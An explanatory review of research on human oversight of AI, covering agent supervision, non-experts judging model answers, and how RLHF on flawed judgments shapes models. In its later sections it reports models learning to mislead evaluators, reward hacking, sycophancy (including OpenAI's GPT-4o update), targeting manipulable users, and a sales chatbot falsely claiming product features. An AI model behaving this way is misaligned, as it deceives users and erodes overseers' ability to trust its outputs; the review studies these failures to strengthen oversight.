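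People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions chose it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

People may check less as they get used to the agent. Once they switch approvals off, they no longer review each action before it happens and must notice a mistake in time to stop it. Because approval prompts are on by default, some users may also have turned them off because they found them annoying.

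Anthropic prefers another interpretation, in which users get better at choosing when to check. New users rarely need to interrupt because they have already approved each action. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention than approving dozens of harmless commands. In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. So less intervention can accompany better results, at least when the agent itself is improving.

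We can't tell from the data which reading is right, because users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, according to Claude's own classification. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. If the 32% figure also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

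The comparison between new and experienced users has other problems. Longer turns leave more time to interrupt, so the number of interruptions per turn could rise even if users paid no more attention. All the users signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February 2026 was using the agent about five times a day. These people may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

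To decide between the readings, researchers would need to know how many serious errors each group let through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of new users' turns contain an error, and 18% of experienced users' turns do because they attempt harder tasks. Even if every interruption caught an error, new users would catch five-sixths of the errors in their turns by interrupting, and experienced users would catch only half.

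People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic studied the actions agents took through its developer interface, which other companies use to build products. Anthropic found visible human involvement of some form in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. The company suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. It couldn't see any human checks that its customers carried out elsewhere.

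### Does the design of agents weaken oversight?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people can't approve every action when agents take long series of them. It instead recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. An agent that performs reliably could then earn more freedom. That requires measuring the agent's reliability. Task success is a reasonable basis for this, but it would miss an agent that takes careless risks on the way to good results.

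People asked to approve an agent's work at set points also need something they can judge. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, criticizes OpenAI's assurance to users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control" because they can grant permission, interrupt or take over. The paper argues that a person's presence doesn't amount to oversight. Users can oversee an agent only if its builders deliberately create ways to do so.

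Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that current agents make their supervisors worse at supervising. Catching an agent's mistakes takes attention, critical judgment and skill in the task. People keep up these skills through practice, so the longer they rely on agents to do the work, the less able they become to notice mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to take supervisors' needs as seriously as agents' capabilities, with interfaces that prompt critical judgment and workplace routines that maintain skills.

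This position paper draws on earlier research into automation and doesn't measure people who supervise agents. The mechanism is plausible, and He and colleagues also cite work suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to check its output. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users doesn't fit the idea that people simply stop paying attention, but it doesn't measure their skill. A direct test would give people trajectories with planted errors before and after several months of working with agents, and compare their results with those of people who had worked without agents.

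### Can users tell whether AI helped them?

A 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that users can be wrong even about whether AI saved them time. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterward they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

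The average estimate was off by about 40 percentage points and in the wrong direction, which suggests a systematic error. Waiting for an AI may feel less tiring than writing code, and people may mistake less effort for less time. But the trial measured speed, and people who misjudge their speed could still judge the code's quality correctly.

The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. He and colleagues estimate that developers at the company they studied completed about 1.5 times as many pull requests once they were using April 2026-level AI. The gains were smallest in older code. The researchers consider this consistent with METR's result, since the developers in METR's study also worked on mature projects.

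METR said in February 2026 that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier. But it couldn't get a reliable figure from its follow-up experiment, because many developers no longer wanted to take part, or to submit certain tasks, if they might have to work without AI. Even where AI now saves time, developers could still misjudge how much, because faster tools don't necessarily make people better at estimating their own speed.

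## Can people judge answers outside their expertise?

People are poor judges of answers outside their field, even when the answer is short and they have plenty of time. Consulting an AI model makes them more accurate, but they tend to outperform the model alone only when they have information the model lacks or can check its answers against evidence they understand.

Short exam questions isolate the effect of missing expertise better than long reports or agent runs, because a non-expert can read the whole question and still not know the answer.

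### Short questions that need a specialist

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be "Google-proof", or hard for a clever outsider to answer even with a search engine. The accuracy figures below come from a summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

| Who answered | Accuracy | Estimated share of answers known |
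|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0% |
| Skilled non-experts, with web access and over 30 minutes per question on average | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 19% |
| Experts in the field | 65% | 53% |
| Experts, after discounting errors they recognized in hindsight | 74% | 65% |

The last column is based on the assumption that people either know an answer or pick one of the four options at random, so someone who knows a share k of the answers scores k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, non-experts could answer only about one question in eight after half an hour of searching. Experts also missed many questions in their own fields, much as the specialists in the DeepFact study missed errors in theirs.

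GPQA tested whether people could find the right answer, which may be harder than judging an answer that comes with an explanation. But an explanation helps only if the reader can tell whether its reasoning is good. A rater who knew 12% of the answers and guessed at random between two candidate answers on the rest would choose correctly 56% of the time.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the best AI models passed the expert range within about a year of GPQA's creation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 96.0% for the model of that name and 92.6% to 95.3% for five other recent ones. Scores are now so high that two independent testers have retired the test. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page is archived, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the test among its "legacy" evaluations.

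These recent scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The scores therefore can't be compared directly with the experts' 65% on the full set.

### Consulting an unreliable model

A rater who lacks expertise could try to get it from the model. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using a design called sandwiching that Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, and experts then check the results. Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they didn't need the experts.

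One task used questions from MMLU, a collection of practice exams for school, university and professional students. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Each story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five, so they were limited more by time than by expertise. In both tasks, they could ask a chat model anything before choosing one of four answers.

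| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People consulting the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people consulting the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who consulted the model did much better than either the model alone or people without it. They reported asking for single facts and definitions before asking about the question as a whole. Many restarted the conversation to see whether the model would repeat its answer, and they learned to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

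The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions in each condition. The researchers also excluded one person from each task who had scored 84% or 89% unaided, well above the model, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. They acknowledge that this exclusion makes it harder to observe cases where the model doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which isn't possible when supervising a model on an open problem.

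Their confidence was also a poor guide to their errors. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but about 16 of those answers were wrong. These made up most of the group's 22 errors. The voting method multiplied the participants' probabilities as if their errors were independent, but all four had consulted the same model and could share its errors.

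### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped their participants succeed. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the transcripts and found a pattern that suggests a simpler explanation for the participants' success on the exam questions. The figures below come from the paper's extended version (2025) and include a replication that Bowman's team ran with a stronger model.

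| Task | Average messages sent when the final answer was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, original experiment | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| Exam questions, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| Story questions, original experiment | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| Story questions, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On the exam questions, each additional message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a right answer in the original experiment and a 15% drop in the replication. In the original experiment, people did best when they sent no messages. If cross-examination exposed the model's errors, we might expect longer conversations to improve accuracy.

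Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered a question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise deferred to the model. A short calculation shows how far that could get them. Let k be the share of questions the person knows, a the model's accuracy on those questions and b its accuracy on the others. Then

model alone = ka + (1 − k)b

person who defers when unsure = k + (1 − k)b

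gain over the model = k(1 − a).

Unaided participants scored 57.2% on the exam questions, which corresponds to knowing about 43% of the answers and guessing the rest. If they had instead used the model's answer whenever they didn't know their own, they would have scored between 76% and 80%, depending on how well they prompted the model and assuming it was equally accurate on questions they knew and questions they didn't. With the model's help, participants scored 75.4%, so they could have reached that score without any skill at catching its errors on unfamiliar questions.

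It doesn't rule out such skill either. The same calculation gives 72% to 77% for the story questions, where participants scored 76.8% and the strategy should have been much less useful. People may also have talked longer on the exam questions because those questions were harder. In that case, the extra messages could have helped even though accuracy was lower where people sent more of them. To settle this, researchers would have to vary how long people talk to the model about the same questions.

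The formula also shows why the strategy stops being oversight as models improve. The person improves the joint score only by correcting the model's errors on questions they can already answer. With k at 43%, this adds 18 percentage points if the model gets 57% of those questions right, but less than half a point if it gets 99% right. On all other questions, the person repeats the model's answer, so they catch none of its errors. A stronger model could produce a better joint score while the person catches almost no errors.

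The story questions probably showed no such pattern because nobody could know the answers in advance. The five-minute limit kept conversations short and left too little time to read the whole story, so participants had to rely on the model to find relevant passages for almost every question. They could still check its answers without prior knowledge, because the story was in plain English and they could search it for a name or phrase the model had mentioned. A layperson judging a surgical question often can't check answers this way, because the evidence itself takes training to understand.

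### Chatting with a model about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants' own knowledge could hardly help. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that very few people speak. Every question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and gave a new estimate. The researchers' instructions included the tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants.

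The researchers asked GPT-3.5 each question beforehand, then chose four questions for each participant, exactly three of which the model had answered correctly. Half the participants also read two arguments by the model before the chat, one for each possible answer.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
| People after the chat, without the arguments | 69% |
| People after the chat, with arguments for both answers | 73% |
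| Model alone | 75% |

The model did significantly better than people who had only chatted with it. People who had also read the arguments did not differ significantly from the model, but they didn't improve significantly more than the chat-only group, so the gap between 69% and 73% could be due to chance.

Participants who scored 55% on two-option questions knew about 10% of the answers, by the same know-or-guess estimate as before. If they had answered those questions themselves and accepted the model's answer on the rest, they would have scored at most 2.5 percentage points above the model. Instead, they scored about four points below it because they overruled it at the wrong times. Across both groups, participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions where the model's initial answer was wrong, but got about 100 of the 576 questions wrong where it was right.

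Some participants did catch errors. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which someone was right although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person got the model to contradict itself, pieced together information from different questions, or both. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the chat and argued for it. The rest included lucky guesses and slips. Questioning the model exposed its error in about one in five of the cases where it was initially wrong. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or conceals its errors well.

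Reading arguments for both answers seems to have made people defer less to the model. They moved less toward its initial answer, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison in advance, but it fits some results on debate between models. However, the probabilities these participants gave were less accurate overall, because confidently deferring to a model improves accuracy when the model is right three times out of four.

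Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Teams of people and AI typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but usually beat both when the people were better. That fits the idea that people add most when they have something the model lacks. Across all the experiments, teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, but this didn't hold when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 were counted.

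### Researching a model's answer online

The chats had lasted only about seven minutes per question, and participants had no outside source to check the model against. Recchia and colleagues removed both limits in a longer experiment. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to spend several weeks answering 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. One question offered two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral, which differed by one word.

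Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received research guidelines, which were questions GPT-4 had suggested investigating to test its own answer.

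| Who answered | Accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |
| People who saw its answer and did research | 74% | 4 points |
| People who also had research guidelines | 73% | 6 points |
| Ten people who did research without any AI | 73% | 12 points |

After hours of research, people's answers were no more accurate than the answer they had started with. The guidelines didn't help either. In the first wave of 67 participants, people who had them did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). That gap disappeared in a second wave of 39, when the team added a $15 bonus per correct answer and gave clearer permission to research for longer.

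Weak guidelines may be part of the reason. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, a specialist reviewed its six suggestions and judged an average of only 39% likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer. Even among those the model had marked high priority, the figure was 55%.

The most worrying result was that people's average confidence in the model's wrong answers to those 12 questions rose when they read the answers and rose again after they researched them. The increase was smaller than for right answers, so the research wasn't useless. One participant found nothing online that disputed a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

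Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports one's existing beliefs and undervalue information that conflicts with them. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to contrary evidence. The two can reinforce each other. Automation bias inclines raters to believe the answer before they start checking it, and confirmation bias then affects what they look for and how they interpret it.

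People can reasonably become more confident in an answer after searching for problems and finding none. If wrong answers are more likely than right ones to be contradicted online, finding no contradiction is evidence for the answer. But people who weighed this evidence correctly would also sometimes find a contradiction and lose a lot of confidence, so their average confidence across many wrong answers should fall, and here it rose. Either bias or misleading evidence would explain this. GPT-4 may have failed on exactly the questions where the most accessible sources are misleading, and people searching the same sources could make the same mistake without being biased. Checking how the group without AI did on these 12 questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

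A layperson who wants the right answer and knows that the model is usually right can reasonably defer to it. But if their judgment is meant to check the model, deferring means that it provides no independent information about whether the model is right.

The spread of scores suggests that many participants relied on the model in this way. If each answer had an independent 74% chance of being right, luck alone would spread people's scores on 48 questions by about six percentage points. Among people who saw GPT-4's answer without guidelines, the spread was only four points, which suggests that they tended to get the same questions right and wrong. Raters like these would often agree with each other, mostly because they relied on the same model.

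The scores of the ten people without AI varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this is only a hint that seeing an answer first can hold good researchers back. Bowman and colleagues cite some independent support for this, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which teams did worse when people saw the AI's answer and explanation before trying the problem themselves.

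Doing the research before seeing the model's answer would also make agreement with the model more informative. If people alone are right 73% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 62% of two-option questions and be right on 89% of those. Shared errors would lower that 89%, and a person who has already adopted the model's answer adds no reliability by agreeing with it.

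Recchia and colleagues tested two simple forms of help on questions with only two options, and they say their null results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. Expert judges might be less prone to confirmation bias, and stronger methods such as debate over several rounds might overcome it. The participants may not all have been equally motivated. The models also date from 2023, so the experiments don't show whether people would catch a larger or smaller share of the rarer errors that current models make.

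The researchers ask that future tests include a harder comparison. Many debate experiments compare debate with a single adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusts the adviser does badly. In practice, a model usually argues for the answer it considers right, and trusting it works well most of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using a scalable oversight method had done better than judges who simply consulted such a frontier model.

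## What does training on unreliable judgments do to a model?

The effect depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Enough comparisons can overcome random errors, though the extra comparisons make training more expensive. When the errors are systematic and raters share them, more comparisons teach those errors to the model more reliably, and training favors the outputs that raters wrongly accept.

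### Random errors

Suppose each judgment is right with probability p and the errors are independent. Count a right judgment as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The long-run average is then 2p − 1, while chance variation in the average of n judgments shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The average becomes informative once 2p − 1 is clearly larger than this variation, so the number of judgments needed grows as

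n ∝ 1 / (2p − 1)².

| Accuracy of each judgment (p) | 1 / (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2 |
| 83% (the estimate for short summaries) | 2.3 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 65% | 11 |
| 60% | 25 |
| 55% | 100 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

Raters who are right 55% of the time must therefore supply 25 times as many judgments as raters who are right 75% of the time. If a judgment at 55% accuracy costs a dollar, a developer would save money by paying anything less than $25 for one at 75%. This is a reason to hire experts, provided they are more accurate.

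The rule is approximate. A majority vote of three raters who are each 75% accurate is right about 84% of the time. Matching that with raters who are 55% accurate takes about a hundred of them, so the ratio is closer to 33.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived the same factor for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method corrects for the share of wrong labels, which the developer has to know or estimate. They tested it by training a model to write positive movie reviews, using 10,000 pairs of reviews with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Ordinary DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.88 on the flipped labels, while the corrected method reached 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels.

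*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a similar result from 300,000 simulated comparisons, of which noise had reversed about a third. Performance followed the same trend as without noise, though slightly less closely, and the researchers expect that more comparisons would make the trend clearer.

Both experiments used computer-generated noise, which was not biased toward longer, more confident or more agreeable answers the way human raters often are.

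### Systematic errors

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree with it or correct it. In this invented example, 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees. Many unreliable comparisons can together identify the better of two systems when raters favor it more often than not. Here raters favor the wrong answer, so it wins a majority of 101 comparisons 98% of the time, and collecting more comparisons makes it even more likely to win.

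The reward model then learns to score the agreeing answer higher, by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The next stage of RLHF enlarges the effect. Maximizing the reward with the drift penalty β described earlier gives, in the ideal case,

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where r is the reward model's score. With only two possible answers, the odds that the model agrees with the user are multiplied by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). A smaller β allows the model to move further from its original behavior.

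| How often the model agreed before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.8% | 5% |

Training amplifies whichever answer raters favor, so a modest bias among raters can become something the model does nearly every time. This is also why RLHF works with noisy data. If 60% of ratings favored the correct answer, the model would learn to give it almost every time.

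The last row shows that training on unreliable judgments does much less damage to a model that almost never agrees with a false belief to begin with. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Training makes an unwanted behavior more common when that behavior is overrepresented among high-reward answers, and the change is small if the original model strongly favors one kind of answer.

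They also show that counting votes isn't enough to predict the bias. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 2% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, yet it gets slightly less reward than the corrections do on average, because the reward model gives a lopsided defeat more weight than a narrow win.

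Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by adding a user's mistaken suggestion, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that accepted the mistake had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts.

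They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the scores favored agreement, and more accurate on the others. Because the reward models favored accurate answers on most prompts, an overall average could easily make them look successful.

The experiment can't show how much of the bias came from people, because a reward model may fail to recognize a correct answer even if its raters did. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing the model whenever it agrees with a false belief. This requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and they didn't test their version of the penalty in training.

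### People judging a model before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The study used two small open models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as approval.

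The question-answering model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. It went through RLHF in two separate versions:

- One used a task-specific reward model, trained on human evaluations of answers and arguments.
- The other used a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

The researchers rewarded the programming model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, instead of using a learned reward model. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with people's judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's judgments.

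The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. They trained the candidates and removed careless ones first. Each dataset supplied 250 questions. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

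| | Answers, general reward | Answers, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Human error rate before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Human error rate after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models' accuracy barely changed. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated false positives only on questions that a model got wrong both before and after RLHF. People accepted far more of these wrong outputs after training. With the task-specific reward, they accepted more than half, which is worse than chance.

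The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the model's work after RLHF. They used the full three minutes for answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

Their written explanations suggest that, before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then ended up defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Incorrect programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed only 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests, compared with 58% for the one written before, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

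Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the answer key or the full set of tests. These models became more accurate, and people's false positive rate rose much less. The training method was otherwise the same, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original paper's code and found that its setup was not ordinary RLHF, although the paper presents it that way.

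The reward models for question answering received only the question, the two answer options, and the model's answer and argument. Without the story, they could score how plausible an argument sounded but couldn't check it. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of the story. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened texts and classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened version.

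A model trained on unreliable judgments can hardly improve its reward by giving correct answers more often, but it can still learn to make its answers sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models chose option A almost every time in some runs and option B almost every time in others.

They then corrected the version that used the general reward model by giving the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original paper had found almost no improvement. Reward and accuracy increased together, so the results no longer showed the sign of reward hacking, which is a rising reward without better answers.

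In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the other changes but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking didn't return. In their summary, they attribute the effect in the original experiment entirely to the missing text, yet this result suggests that the choice of model or the other changes also mattered. The missing text clearly explains why the original model couldn't learn to answer correctly.

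According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information and shortened the texts by design, because realistic human evaluation has these features. The first author added that human judges in earlier research on debate hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking arguments, and that Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention these design choices.

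A table in an appendix to the original paper does list the reward models' inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the inputs for the model in training, which did receive part of it, so a reader could easily miss that the reward models didn't receive the story. The table doesn't mention the shortened texts.

The reply is partly convincing. A rater who judges a cited report without opening the sources is in much the same position as a reward model that was never given the story, and people in the original experiment had time to read perhaps a fifth of the passage. But most raters can check something, so the experiment is better evidence about training with almost no access to the truth than about RLHF in general.

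### What still holds

People accepted more of the models' wrong outputs after RLHF, and that finding holds whether or not the training was realistic. The critique does change the explanation for why the models became misleading, and how often we should expect this to happen elsewhere.

People also judged the model's outputs poorly before RLHF. They were wrong on about 41% to 43% of answers and 31% of programs, even though they had passed a screening and could earn more by being right. Training on judgments that are 57% to 59% accurate would take roughly 30 to 50 times as many comparisons as training on perfect ones, even if every error were random.

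The critique affects the programming result less, but about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat this training with corrections, so nobody knows how much of the increase from 31.3% to 45.7% would remain.

They didn't rerun the human study either. A model can become more accurate and still be more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose that in the corrected setup, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that people accept) still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, while the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wrong answers that people accepted would fall from 24% to 20% of all answers, so users would be better off overall. But people would catch a much smaller share of the remaining errors, and later rounds of training on their judgments would reward those errors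 more often.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

The clearest case in a deployed model is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

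The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users can favor agreeable answers.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both had good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive signals from users. None of its release tests evaluated sycophancy.

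The trial was a weak check because such trials also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn those ratings should do well on them, whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of the training. Still, one success doesn't show that developers should always trust such impressions over measurements, since companies rarely publish cases where an expert's unease was unfounded.

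OpenAI's account is also an early assessment by the company that made the mistake. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings, so we can't tell how much they contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a more controlled comparison from a product test at Meta, which randomly assigned users to three versions of a model that gave different weight to predicted "Love" reactions. The heaviest weight produced the 28% rise in these reactions mentioned earlier, while a moderate weight raised them by 9.7%. The heavily weighted version also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because warm goodbyes attract "Love" reactions. User feedback may therefore be useful in small amounts but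 harmful when training relies on it too much.

*CharacterFlywheel* reached a similar conclusion after a failed experiment. It stopped using predicted user reactions as a direct training reward and kept them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. One problem was that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings partly from the kind of conversation, without judging the answer.

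Users know what they wanted, which makes their feedback valuable, but they may also be more biased than hired raters because they judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that someone who wrote a prompt containing a mistaken belief is more likely to hold that belief, and so to prefer an answer that confirms it.

**Targeting a few users.** Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. At that rate, a reviewer who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The experiment shows that training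 can produce this behavior, but not how common it is in real products, because the users were simulated.

### Feedback after the consequences

Users often rate advice before they know how it turned out. A shopping assistant can earn a good rating by falsely saying that a television has the features a customer wants. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested what happens when customers give their rating after finding out whether the television has those features.

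In the main experiment, a chatbot had information about the features of three products, and a customer played by another language model had to ask about them. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for instance. After the conversation, the customer either bought a product or left. The language model playing the customer also judged the chatbot, so the training data contained no human judgments.

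One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given immediately after the conversation. As training continued, its ratings rose but customers made worse purchases. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The other version learned from ratings given after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the customer's needs. Both its ratings and the quality of purchases rose.

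Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Each person used one chatbot to help choose a product, then rated the chatbot. Those who bought a product learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, after which buyers could keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
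| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, although one led them to much worse choices. The value of a choice is −1 if the product failed to meet the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable product. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of their choices.

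Simulated outcomes can help even when the simulation is imperfect. In ordinary RLHF, raters have to predict how useful an answer will be, and the answer can make them too optimistic. If the outcome comes from a simulation that the chatbot's words can't influence, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. Errors in the simulation could still teach the chatbot something false, but its answers couldn't cause those errors.

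Real outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose good advice leads to a better result than bad advice only 60% of the time. Comparisons based on results would then be as noisy as a rater with 60% accuracy, and would require about 25 times as much data as perfect judgments. But if luck is equally likely to help good and bad advice, these errors are random, and a large enough dataset would still teach the model to give good advice. Collecting more immediate ratings would not teach it to do so if raters favor pleasant falsehoods.

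This approach is easiest when the outcome is quick to learn and easy to understand, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. It is harder when consequences take years to appear, as with a database design, or have many causes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for such cases. Even in hindsight, a layperson may not recognize a bad outcome or know that the advice caused it.

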